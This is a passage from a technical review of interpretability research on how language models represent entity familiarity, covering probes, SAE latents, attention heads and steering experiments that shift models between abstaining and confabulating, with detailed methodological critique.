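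Brzezinka asked twelve instruction-tuned models, in Polish, to say in one sentence who or what each entity was. The activations come from the final prompt token, whereas those used for KEEN and the familiarity latents come from the final entity token. By the end of the prompt, the model may have retrieved facts about the entity, so the results may not hold at the last token of the name.

For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular deciles from the fabricated names, then used it to score all 1,200 real entities. The table shows the rank correlation between these scores and pageviews, averaged over the four groups. The last column comes from a separate test of the largest model in each family, on 240 real and 80 fabricated names that were not used to train the probe.

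| Model family | Correlation with pageviews | Real vs fabricated, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built for Polish | 0.35 (1.5B), 0.43 (4.5B), 0.44 (7B), 0.57 (11B) | 0.934 |
| PLLuM, further trained on Polish text | 0.29 (4B), 0.36 (8B), 0.28 (12B) | 0.903 |
| Gemma-4, multilingual | 0.09 (E4B), 0.09 (12B) | 0.871 |
| Qwen3, multilingual | 0.08 (1.7B), 0.00 (4B), 0.11 (14B) | 0.859 |

In the Polish-adapted models, more popular names get higher familiarity scores, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation is at most 0.11, although their probes still separate real names from fabricated ones fairly well. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3's correlation hardly changes between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest Bielik model has a higher correlation than any Gemma-4 or Qwen3 model.

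Models within a family share much of their training data and design, so the table is closer to four independent observations than twelve. Comparing models before and after further training gives more convincing evidence. PLLuM-12B started as Mistral NeMo and PLLuM-8B as Llama 3.1 8B, and both were then pretrained further on Polish text. The correlation with popularity rose from 0.102 in Mistral NeMo to 0.277 in PLLuM-12B, and from 0.193 in Llama to 0.359 in PLLuM-8B. The architecture, tokenizer, names and pageviews were the same in each comparison. PLLuM also went through instruction tuning, which could account for some of the change, but the extra Polish text is the more natural explanation.

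The size of these correlations depends a lot on the choice of names. In a pilot with the earlier dataset, which contains only very famous and very obscure real names, the average correlation with pageviews was 0.75. Leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation. Brzezinka's training method also favors fame, because all the probe's positive examples are popular names. A direction that separates Poland's most famous athletes from fabricated ones may well place a moderately famous athlete in between. But the same method produced almost no relationship with popularity in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, so it can't alone explain the gradation in Bielik and PLLuM.

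Brzezinka also tested whether the probe depends on the language of the question, using the earlier dataset with four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models. The test replaced the Polish opening of each question with an English one, such as "Who is", and left the name unchanged. Probes trained in one language and tested in the other kept 96 to 101 percent of their AUROC for distinguishing famous from fabricated names. When the test names were also new to the probe, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100 percent, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93 percent.

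Gemma-4's signal was weak with Polish questions and slightly weaker with English ones, where its AUROC was lower by 0.001 to 0.034 on average. The weakness therefore seems to come from how Gemma-4 represents the names rather than from trouble understanding Polish questions. Because the names were in Polish in both versions, the test can't show whether their spelling matters.

### Exposure in the training data

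Pageviews measure public interest, so they are a proxy for exposure only if people look up the same things that appear in training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured exposure directly by counting mentions of 2,000 entities, including mentions by unambiguous alias, in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo 3 models. For each of five entity types, they selected the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned entities from a larger sample.

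The rank correlation between mentions and pageviews averaged 0.76 over all entities but only 0.10 among the rarely mentioned ones. For rarely mentioned people it was 0.003. Some of this drop is expected, since a narrower range of exposure makes any correlation smaller. Still, pageviews are nearly useless for ranking obscure people by exposure. Brzezinka's lowest deciles probably have the same problem, and the lowest one includes articles with no views. The familiarity scores may therefore follow exposure more closely than they follow pageviews.

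The OLMo models' written answers provide some support for this. Mozafari and colleagues asked the models which of two entities was more popular and combined the answers into a ranking. Among rarely mentioned entities, this ranking had an average correlation with exposure of about 0.3, three times the figure for pageviews. The ranking is based on the models' answers, so the activations at a name could behave differently.

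Exposure to a name is also different from exposure to facts about it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this difference in OLMo 1B and 7B and in GPT-J. They did not measure a familiarity signal. They looked at relations such as which instrument a musician plays, and tested how well a simple linear formula could approximate the model's recall:

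o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples. To test the formula, they used it to edit the vector for Miles Davis and checked whether the model now answered "guitar".

Success on this test had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in training, averaged over the relation. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Relations became almost perfectly linear above an average of about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. But the models could recall some facts from far fewer joint appearances. OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84 percent of the time, although the two appeared together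 only about 21 times on average. The linear formula worked poorly for this relation.

A model could be familiar with an athlete's name but not know their birth date, because the name might appear in thousands of match reports that never mention the date. For most names, familiarity and knowledge probably rise together, because text that mentions someone often also contains facts about them. A signal could therefore measure exposure to the name and still correlate substantially with accuracy, as KEEN does.

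### Existence

Existence can't explain the familiarity latents, because all the entities in Ferrando and colleagues' search are real. The songs released after the knowledge cutoff are also real, yet most of them activate the unknown-entity latent. Brzezinka's earlier study measured how concentrated a model's MLP activations were. This measure separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, which a signal of existence should not do.

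Fictional characters and places can help test whether the signal tracks existence, since they can be common in training data without being real. The closest evidence comes from probabilities rather than activations. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probability a model gives to the answer in a statement. For statements about the locations of cities, Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.181 on true statements, 0.172 on fictional ones and 0.019 on synthetic ones with made-up names, so fictional places were nearly as familiar as real ones by this measure. A familiarity signal based on exposure should give a similar result, but a direct test would need activations at the names.

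The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are more compatible with a signal that tracks existence. Their probes separate real Polish names from fabricated ones but hardly distinguish famous names from obscure ones. This is roughly the pattern expected if the probes detect existence, but it would also appear if they detect that the fabricated names look slightly wrong.

### Spelling

Invented names such as "King Zephyrion" can look fake even to someone who knows no history, and a simple classifier could learn to flag unusual letter combinations. An AUROC near 1 on such names is therefore little evidence that a model has learned anything about the real ones. To avoid this problem, Brzezinka used well-formed Polish names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz".

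Even plausible invented names can differ from real ones in token count. Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own tokens, so famous names often need fewer. In the earlier Bielik dataset, famous athletes' names averaged 3.19 tokens under one tokenizer and fabricated ones 3.90. Token count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because a major city with a single-token name has no invented counterpart of the same length.

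For the larger dataset, Brzezinka selected fabricated names whose token counts were distributed like those of the real names. Within each group, token count separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57 under the two Bielik tokenizers. The matching also held for the other model families, where the highest AUROC for any group was 0.56.

Names matched for length can still differ in spelling, so Brzezinka trained classifiers on character n-grams, short runs of adjacent characters such as "ewa", "wan" and "and" in Lewandowski. The best of these classifiers, which had no access to a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.786. The probes on activations reached 0.859 in Qwen3-14B and up to 0.934 in Bielik-11B, so they must use something beyond these letter patterns.

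The margin is fairly small, though. For Qwen3-14B, letter patterns alone get about four-fifths of the way from chance to the probe's AUROC, and for Bielik-11B about two-thirds. The probes may not rely on spelling to that extent, since they could reach the same result another way. Brzezinka also did not match the names on how common their first names and surnames are or how natural their word endings are, so a better spelling classifier might use both to exceed 0.786.

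Ferrando and colleagues considered a related explanation, which they call the token likelihood hypothesis. A model that has read "12 Angry" can easily predict "Men", but it has no way to predict the last word of an unfamiliar title. A latent that responded to such surprises would appear to detect unknown entities. Fame and predictability do go together. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scores each name by the average log-probability of its tokens:

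(1/L) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)

where L is the number of tokens in the name. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between this score and pageviews averaged 0.70.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether predictability alone could explain the latents by comparing latent activations with token probabilities on ordinary web text. The correlations were close to zero in all three models. In Gemma 2 2B, they were 0.067 for the known-entity latent and 0.000 for the unknown-entity latent. They concluded that predictability alone can't explain the latents.

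This test is less decisive than the numbers suggest, because the latents fire so rarely. Suppose a latent is simply on or off and fires on a share p of tokens. If token probabilities are Δ standard deviations higher when it fires, the correlation is

r = Δ √(p(1 − p))

For the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, p = 0.006, so the square root is only 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 therefore corresponds to a large Δ, almost 0.9. The calculation is approximate because real activations also vary in strength, but it shows that a tiny correlation does not rule out a strong link between the latent and predictable tokens.

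For the unknown-entity latent, a correlation of zero is better evidence, although Ferrando and colleagues note that the latent fires on tokens that are somewhat less predictable than average. A sharper test would use only names and compare known and unknown ones whose last tokens are equally predictable.

### Giving a model new facts

Another test keeps the name the same and changes what the model has learned about the entity. For each of 20 entities, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity, updating less than 0.5 percent of the parameters. They then applied the KEEN probe trained before fine-tuning. On average, accuracy on questions about the entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. The entity's fame and the spelling of its name had not changed, so neither can explain the increase.

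Fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering questions about other entities, but their KEEN scores stayed about the same. To find out why, Gottesman and Geva took one of the fine-tuned models and selected 85 entities whose average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 without a matching fall in KEEN score. They copied the vectors at the name from layers 20 to 23 into layer 30, skipping the layers in between. This brought accuracy back almost to its original level.

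The information about these entities was apparently still present at their names, and the fine-tuned model failed to use it. The method somewhat overstates the recovery, because it counts an answer as correct if copying from any one of the four layers produced it. Even so, the result helps to show that KEEN measures something closer to the information the model has stored about an entity than to the answers the model will give.

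However, the fine-tuning test can't separate knowledge from exposure. The model was trained on the paragraphs up to 100 times, so it was repeatedly exposed to the name while learning the facts. A useful control would be to fine-tune a second copy on text that repeats the name just as often but contains no facts about it. If the KEEN score rose by the same amount, the probe would be measuring exposure.

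Researchers could also supply the facts in the prompt, for example by describing Wilson Brown's career and birthplace before asking a question about him. Because attention is causal, the facts would have to come before the mention of the name at which the signal is measured. A signal that reflects the information available about a person should then move toward the values for known names, while one that reflects exposure during training should change little. The control prompt would need to mention Wilson Brown equally often without describing him, since repeating a name makes its tokens easier to predict. Neither Gottesman and Geva nor Brzezinka ran this experiment, which would take fairly little compute.

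### What the controls rule out

Spelling alone does not explain the signal, because the probes do better than letter patterns on length-matched names and KEEN scores change even when the spelling doesn't. But spelling probably contributes to many of the published results, especially those based on fabricated names, and it could account for most of the separation in Qwen3-14B.

Existence can't explain a signal that separates two groups of real names, as the latents in Gemma 2 and the signals in Bielik do. It could still explain the probes in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, where no test has separated existence from spelling.

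Public fame alone doesn't explain the signal, because the same names with the same pageviews produce a graded signal in PLLuM and a much weaker one in the models it was built from. Exposure to the names in training explains this difference well. It also fits Che and Li's finding that the known-entity latent is lower for an entity's rare alias than for its common name.

None of the controls separates exposure from knowledge. Brzezinka found that familiarity scores help predict wrong answers in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B even after accounting for pageviews, but pageviews are a poor measure of exposure for obscure names, so the scores may reflect exposure that pageviews miss. The near-perfect separation in the smallest Bielik model, which gets most facts about famous athletes wrong, is easier to explain by exposure than by knowledge. KEEN is the most likely to measure knowledge, because Gottesman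 and Geva trained it on accuracy, but no one has shown that it can distinguish two equally common names when the model has learned many facts about one and few about the other.

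## How familiarity affects attention and the recall of facts

A familiarity signal could affect an answer by changing how strongly attention heads in later layers attend to the name. In the standard account of recall, these heads carry an entity's attributes from its final token to the final prompt token, where the model forms its answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that the latents they found help control this step. On this view, an active unknown-entity latent makes the heads attend less to the name, so fewer attributes reach the final prompt token. An active known-entity latent would have the opposite effect.

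### How a direction can change attention

A head's attention to a name depends on two vectors, a query q from the final prompt token and a key from the final entity token. The key is a linear function Kx of the residual stream x at the name. A closer match between query and key gives a higher score:

s = q·Kx / √n

where n is the number of entries in the key. The head then converts its scores for all tokens into weights that add up to 1. If steering adds αd to the residual stream at the name, the new score is

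s′ = s + α(q·Kd) / √n

Attention falls if q·Kd is negative and rises if it is positive. If a head gives half of its attention to the name, lowering the score by 2 would reduce that share to about 12 percent.

The formula leaves out some details, such as the normalization before each attention layer, but it shows why steering results need careful interpretation. For most directions, q·Kd is not exactly zero, so a large enough α could change attention even if the direction is unrelated to familiarity.

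### Patching a known name into an unknown one

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find out where Gemma 2 2B and 9B carry facts. They ran each model on a clean prompt with a known entity and saved its activations. They then ran it on a corrupted prompt with an unknown entity, replaced one activation with the saved one from the clean run, and let the run continue.

In their example, the clean prompt is about LeBron James and the model predicts "Lakers", while the corrupted prompt is about an unknown player and the model predicts "Warriors". A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it computes probabilities. The share of the logit difference that a patch recovers is

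recovered = [logit(Lakers) − logit(Warriors)] in the patched run / [logit(Lakers) − logit(Warriors)] in the clean run

As a made-up example, suppose the logits for Lakers and Warriors are 18 and 14 in the clean run, a difference of 4, and 13 and 15 in the corrupted run, a difference of −2. If patching the vector at "James" into the corrupted run gives 17 and 14, the difference is 3 and the recovered share is 3/4, or 0.75. A patch that changed nothing would give −2/4, or −0.5. A value of zero means that the two answers are tied.

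The results for players, movies, songs and cities matched the standard account of recall. They locate the route that facts take through the model, but they don't test whether familiarity controls that route. The vector at "James" encodes his identity and team as well as any familiarity signal. Patching transfers all of this at once, so the model could favor "Lakers" just because the patch supplies that fact.

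### Two heads that extract attributes

Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3, mattered for all four entity types. Ferrando and colleagues looked at which tokens each head promotes when it attends to a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promoted Clippers and Raptors, two of his teams, while L20H3 promoted NBA and basketball. For the German city of Detmold, L20H3 promoted German and Germany.

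Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction at the final entity token reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, while adding the known-entity latent's direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues tried a random vector of the same length for comparison.

They then ran a larger comparison in three models, averaging over the heads downstream of the edit. They used 100 prompts and compared each familiarity latent with 10 random latents from the same layer, at the same steering strength. The table shows how many of the 10 comparisons were statistically significant in the expected direction.

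| Model | Steering strength α | Known latent gives higher attention | Unknown latent gives lower attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In most cases, the effect is larger than the disruption any edit of this size would cause. The exception is the unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B, whose effect hardly differs from that of a random latent. The second-best unknown latent in that model passed 9 of 10 tests, so the model may have a similar mechanism that the top latent doesn't capture well. But trying another latent after the first has failed is a more lenient test. The top latent's failure matters because suppressed attention was supposed to explain how unfamiliarity blocks recall.

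### Does familiarity normally set this attention?

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that these directions play a crucial role in regulating attention and, through attention, the extraction of attributes. The steering results support a weaker conclusion that the attention heads are sensitive to the directions.

One reason is that the edit is large. Che and Li found that adding about 3.5 units of the direction of the unknown-entity latent, L15/11898, raises its score by one, so an α of 100 raises it by about 29. This brings an ordinary known name close to 31.7, the highest score they recorded for an unknown name, although the average gap between known and unknown names is only 4.59. If the attention score changes in proportion to α, as in the formula above, the average gap would produce only about a sixth of the steering effect. This is a rough estimate, partly because Che and Li used the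 instruction-tuned version of the model.

Another, simpler explanation for the higher attention to known names is that their vectors have more attributes to match. The vector for LeBron James contains a lot of basketball information, so an attention head that responds to attributes may match it more strongly than an unknown player's vector. Attention would then differ between the two names even if the model had no separate familiarity signal, and the latents might just correlate with how much information the vector contains.

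The experiment measured attention scores, but lower attention to a name does not necessarily stop the model from recalling the fact. Steering at the name also changes both how much weight a head gives the name and what the head copies from it.

A better test would set the latents to values they take on real names, then measure the attention of heads L18H5 and L20H3 and the accuracy of the answers. Che and Li ran this test without the attention measurements and found that the latents have little effect on behavior at such values.

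### Attention and accuracy

The idea that attention to a name matters for accuracy predates the discovery of the familiarity latents. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied factual errors in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They treated a question as a set of constraints, such as "directed by this person" or "won this award", and measured how much each attention head drew from the constraint's tokens. In a question about a basketball player's birth year, the constraint is the player's name.

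Accuracy on the birth-year questions rose with attention to the name. Larger models tended to attend more and answer more questions correctly. However, attention weights alone predicted a player's popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Famous names may therefore receive more attention and get better answers because they appeared more often in the training data, even if the attention contributes little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also noted that the models sometimes attended to the constraint and still answered incorrectly.

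Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these failures include a distinct kind of error, in which the model uses a real association to give a wrong answer, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. When a model invents a birthplace for someone obscure, it has no such association to use.

Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the final prompt token to the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, they found 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

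The heads drew as much from the name in associated errors as in correct answers, and less in unassociated errors. This is partly because the labels depend on blocking the same attention. The practical consequences are clearer from a probe on attention weights, which separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92, but associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. High attention to a name seems to indicate that the model is using what it has learned about the name, correctly or not.

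Only 16 percent of the errors were associated, so the link between attention and accuracy described earlier can still hold on average. But the share was much higher for the most popular entities than for the least popular. Among the most popular, associated errors made up 14 percent of all answers and unassociated errors 34 percent, so about three in ten errors were associated. Among the least popular, the figures were 1 and 94 percent.

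*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about other people whose facts it had not learned. When every training fact of one type, such as the university a person attended, was new, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people it had already learned about. Attention to names also fell as the share of new facts increased.

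Dang and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. The model made far fewer errors on the affected type of fact and on a separate set of real questions from Wikidata. This is good evidence that changes in attention contribute to the errors. But on the real questions, attention to names fell more with the penalty than without it, while accuracy improved, so the amount of attention to a name can't fully explain the errors. They must also depend on what the attention heads copy or how they treat the rest of the question.

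### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

A model can also fail before any attention head reads the name. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) divides errors into enrichment failures, in which the early MLPs don't add the correct attribute at the name, and extraction failures, in which the attribute is there but later attention heads don't select it.

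Their rule classifies each error using the MLP outputs at the final entity token. For each layer, they converted the output into a ranking of the vocabulary and looked up the correct answer's rank. They counted the error as an extraction failure if the answer reached the top 1 percent in at least one layer, and as an enrichment failure otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors |
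|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues checked this division with a form of patching. They added random noise to the name, kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the correct answer, and traced which activations caused the change. Early MLPs at the name mattered most for enrichment failures, and late attention at the final prompt token mattered most for extraction failures.

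The two kinds of failure seem to differ, but the rule probably overcounts extraction failures. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so if the rankings were random and independent, the correct answer would reach the top 1 percent in at least one layer 1 − 0.99³² = 27 percent of the time. Neighboring layers are not independent, which lowers this figure, but common answers such as "France" may rank highly for almost any city. Converting early activations into vocabulary rankings is also approximate, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged.

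For an unfamiliar name, enrichment and extraction are likely to fail together. If the MLPs add few attributes, there is little for the attention heads to extract, and a familiarity signal that lowers attention would make little difference to the answer. The signal would matter more for a name that has attributes but looks unfamiliar, such as a misspelled one.

Newer work suggests that missing knowledge is a smaller part of the problem in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly, or 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. These recall failures are a broader category than the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues described. For example, an MLP might store a fact but not retrieve it at the name, which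 would be both a recall failure and an enrichment failure.

Models can also retrieve facts by other routes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy among the layers that process the name. It also reports that when the request follows the name, as in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", a model can extract attributes at the words of the request as well as at the final prompt token. Lower attention from the final prompt token to the name would not necessarily block the answer, because the model may already have extracted the director at "directed".

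### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect a model's answers to questions about its own knowledge. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B "Are you sure you know the player X? Answer yes or no", with similar questions for the other entity types. They subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes", so a positive difference means that "Yes" is the more probable answer of the two.

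The 2B model favored "Yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown latent's direction to known names reduced the preference for "Yes", and adding the known latent's direction to unknown names increased it slightly. The results for the 9B model were similar.

This difference can shift without changing the answer. If it falls from 3 to 2, the odds of "Yes" over "No" fall from about 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so "Yes" is still much more likely. For unknown names, the model already preferred the wrong answer, and the known latent strengthened that preference. Some of the bias might come from the wording, since a model could favor "Yes" for many questions that begin with "Are you sure". Asking "Is the player X unfamiliar to you?" would help separate a general preference for "Yes" from a mistaken report of familiarity.

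## Steering a model to abstain or to invent

The familiarity latents can shift attention scores and yes-or-no logits, but these effects don't show how the model answers questions. If the signal controls abstention, steering toward "unfamiliar" should make a model decline questions about LeBron James, and steering toward "familiar" should make it invent facts about Wilson Brown. Researchers have produced both effects, but in some models abstention is much easier to produce than invention.

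### Steering with the two latents

Ferrando and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 2B-IT because Google had trained the instruction-tuned model to abstain when it lacks information. They rewrote their unfinished sentences as questions and sampled 100 about unknown entities. They then added a multiple of a latent's direction at the final entity token and at the end-of-instruction tokens, a fixed sequence between the user's question and the model's answer. These tokens include the final prompt token, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, so the results can't show how much the final entity token contributes by itself.

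Ferrando and colleagues used a validation set to choose a steering strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Suppose the original vector has length 1 and the added one has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. Their sum has length √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. Later layers rescale this vector before using it, so everything the original encoded about the player shrinks to 1/2.24, or about 45 percent, of its former size. Steering in almost any direction would have this side effect, and a model might abstain just because it has less information to work with. As a control, the researchers also steered with 10 random latents at the same layer and strength.

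Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model abstain almost 100 percent of the time for all four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly, but it could sometimes cause confabulation. The unedited model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-entity latent was turned up.

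The figure of almost 100 percent is probably too high, because Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases, such as ones about lacking access to real-time information. A response can contain such a phrase and still give an answer. Che and Li repeated the experiment at α = 400 with 400 questions, using a language model to identify abstentions. Steering still raised abstention substantially, from 33.0 to 79.0 percent. Phrase matching would have put the second figure at 92.3 percent.

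The same baseline suggests that the known-entity latent has a weak effect. If the unedited model abstains on about a third of questions about unknown entities, steering toward "familiar" could have reduced that rate substantially, but it reduced it only slightly.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar but smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity latent again increased abstention. The unedited Llama model already declined most questions about unknown entities, so they also tested the latent on questions about known ones. The known-entity latent did not reduce abstention in Llama. These experiments are therefore much better evidence that steering can cause abstention than that it can cause invention.

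### One question at thirteen strengths

Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B-IT where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, while increasing the strength of the unknown-entity latent. Barnhorst is a real basketball player but an unknown entity for the model.

| α | Gemma's response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives his birthplace as Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Gives his birthplace as Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Declines, citing a lack of access to real-time information |
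| 400 | Declines, having found no information about a player of this name |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Declines to give details about his birthplace |
| 700 | Prints a stray question mark and asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1000 | Prints stray characters, then describes "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player |
| 1100 | Gives an instruction to associate Leo Barnhart with baseball |
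| 1200 | Prints part of a word, then apologizes for lacking access to real-time information |

Without steering, the model confabulates an answer. Adding a small steering vector makes the answer vaguer, and adding one about as long as the residual stream vector makes the model abstain. Up to α = 400, this looks like a steady shift from overconfidence to caution, but the trend does not hold at larger values.

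The pattern does not hold at higher strengths. At α = 500, within the range that Ferrando and colleagues used for their main experiment, the model makes up a soccer career. It abstains again at 600, and from 700 onward the text begins to become incoherent. Phrase matching would probably count the apology at 1200 as an abstention, even though it follows a fragment of a word.

One question can't establish at which strengths these changes usually happen, and the best strength will vary by name. But it does show that a stronger push toward "unfamiliar" doesn't always produce more abstention. Measuring abstention at only one strength can also mislead. An experimenter who tested only α = 500 might conclude that this latent causes confabulation.

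### Removing the direction from the weights

Instead of adding the unknown-entity direction, researchers can prevent the model from using it at all. Ferrando and colleagues did this with weight orthogonalization, which edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, each such matrix W becomes

W ← W − W d dᵀ

For a single row w of the matrix, this is

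w ← w − (w·d) d

The formula subtracts the part of the row w that points along d. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1), then w·d = 2, and the new row is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the row no longer writes anything along d. Changing every row of every such matrix in this way prevents all attention heads and MLPs from writing in this direction.

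The edited Gemma 2 2B-IT abstained much less often on questions about unknown entities, and Llama 3.1 8B also abstained less. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the direction plays a crucial role in the model's abstention.

Removing the direction d is better evidence than steering in one respect, because it doesn't add a huge vector to the activations. The model normally writes something along d, and it abstains less when the edit prevents this. But the edit is much broader than steering, since it removes d at every layer and every token. For example, the model might also use d at the final prompt token to produce the words of an abstention. Removing it there would reduce abstention even if the signal at the name had no influence.

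Orthogonalization also affects more than the one latent, because it removes everything the model writes along the latent's direction, including any information unrelated to familiarity. Removing several random directions in the same way would help show how much of the drop is specific to this direction, but Ferrando and colleagues report random latents only as a control for steering.

### Why a base model's latents work in a chat model

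The autoencoders in these experiments learned their latents from the base model's activations on pretraining text. The latents nevertheless control abstention in the chat model, which Google encouraged later, during fine-tuning.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the familiarity signal already existed after pretraining, and that fine-tuning only had to connect it to phrases such as "I don't have access". If fine-tuning had instead created a new detector for unfamiliar names, with its own direction in the residual stream, adding the direction from pretraining would have had little effect on abstention. They cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning also seemed to repurpose existing mechanisms.

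Reuse is plausible, partly because it requires less change. A model that already separates LeBron James from Wilson Brown needs far fewer examples to learn when to abstain than one that must first learn the distinction.

However, the steering result shows only that the direction still exists after fine-tuning and that something in the chat model responds to it, not that the model's ordinary abstentions depend on it. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning would be more informative. If fine-tuning reuses the signal, the latents should separate known from unknown names about equally well at every stage, but small changes in the latents should affect abstention more as fine-tuning proceeds.

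### Steering Gemma-4 in both directions

The clearest evidence that steering can cause invention comes from Brzezinka's study of Polish names. Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B because it was the only model in the study that abstained without intervention. The test used questions in Polish about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 fabricated ones.

Brzezinka took activations at the final prompt token in layer 30 and subtracted the mean for the obscure and fabricated athletes from the mean for the famous ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction d that points toward "familiar". The edit was

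x ← x + α (‖x‖ / √3840) d

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector and 3,840 is its number of coordinates. Since √3840 is about 62, α = 8 adds a vector only 13 percent as long as x, and α = −24 subtracts one that is 39 percent as long. These edits are much smaller than the ones in Gemma 2, which were about twice as long as the vector they changed. But Brzezinka applied them at every position, including each token of the answer as the model wrote it.

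Without steering, the model declined to answer questions about 24 percent of the famous athletes, 81 percent of the obscure ones and 64 percent of the fabricated ones (73 percent for the two unfamiliar groups together). At α = −24, it declined to answer questions about all 42 famous athletes. At α = 8, it answered every question in all three groups. The effect is very large, even though with 42 athletes per group an observed rate of 100 percent is compatible with a true rate as low as 92 percent.

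When Brzezinka steered the model toward "familiar", it invented biographies for people about whom it would otherwise have abstained. The rate of coherent answers about unfamiliar athletes rose from 27 to 100 percent. Brzezinka uses this rate as a proxy for confabulation, but it measures only how often the model answers instead of abstaining, not how much of each biography is false. This hardly matters for the fabricated athletes, because there are no true facts about them to report, but an answer about an obscure real athlete could be partly correct.

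The effect persists when the model samples its answers instead of always choosing the most likely next token. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete, and the average abstention rate was 98 percent for famous athletes at α = −24 and about 2 percent for unfamiliar ones at α = 8.

The random controls are harder to interpret. Brzezinka tried three random directions at the same strengths, and none produced an abstention in Polish. But 39 to 100 percent of their outputs, depending on the strength, failed at least one of four automatic checks for empty, repetitive, non-Polish or jumbled text. Every output failed at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

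The controls therefore show that steering in a random direction doesn't make the model abstain, but a model that can only produce gibberish couldn't abstain anyway. A better control would be a direction that changes the meaning of the text but leaves it readable, such as the difference between athletes and musicians. If that direction didn't affect abstention, the case that familiarity specifically does would be much stronger.

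### What the steered direction contains

Brzezinka's direction, like the probes, could reflect an entity's popularity, its existence or the spelling of its name as well as the model's knowledge of it, and any of these could contribute to the direction's effect on abstention.

Brzezinka also estimated the direction from the same athletes used to test it, which could make the effect look larger than it would be on new names. This is probably a small problem, because a direction estimated from only some of the athletes was almost identical to the full one (cosine similarity 0.999). It also separated famous from unfamiliar athletes about equally well whether or not they had been used to estimate it (AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.802). But this check used saved activations, so it doesn't test steering on new names.

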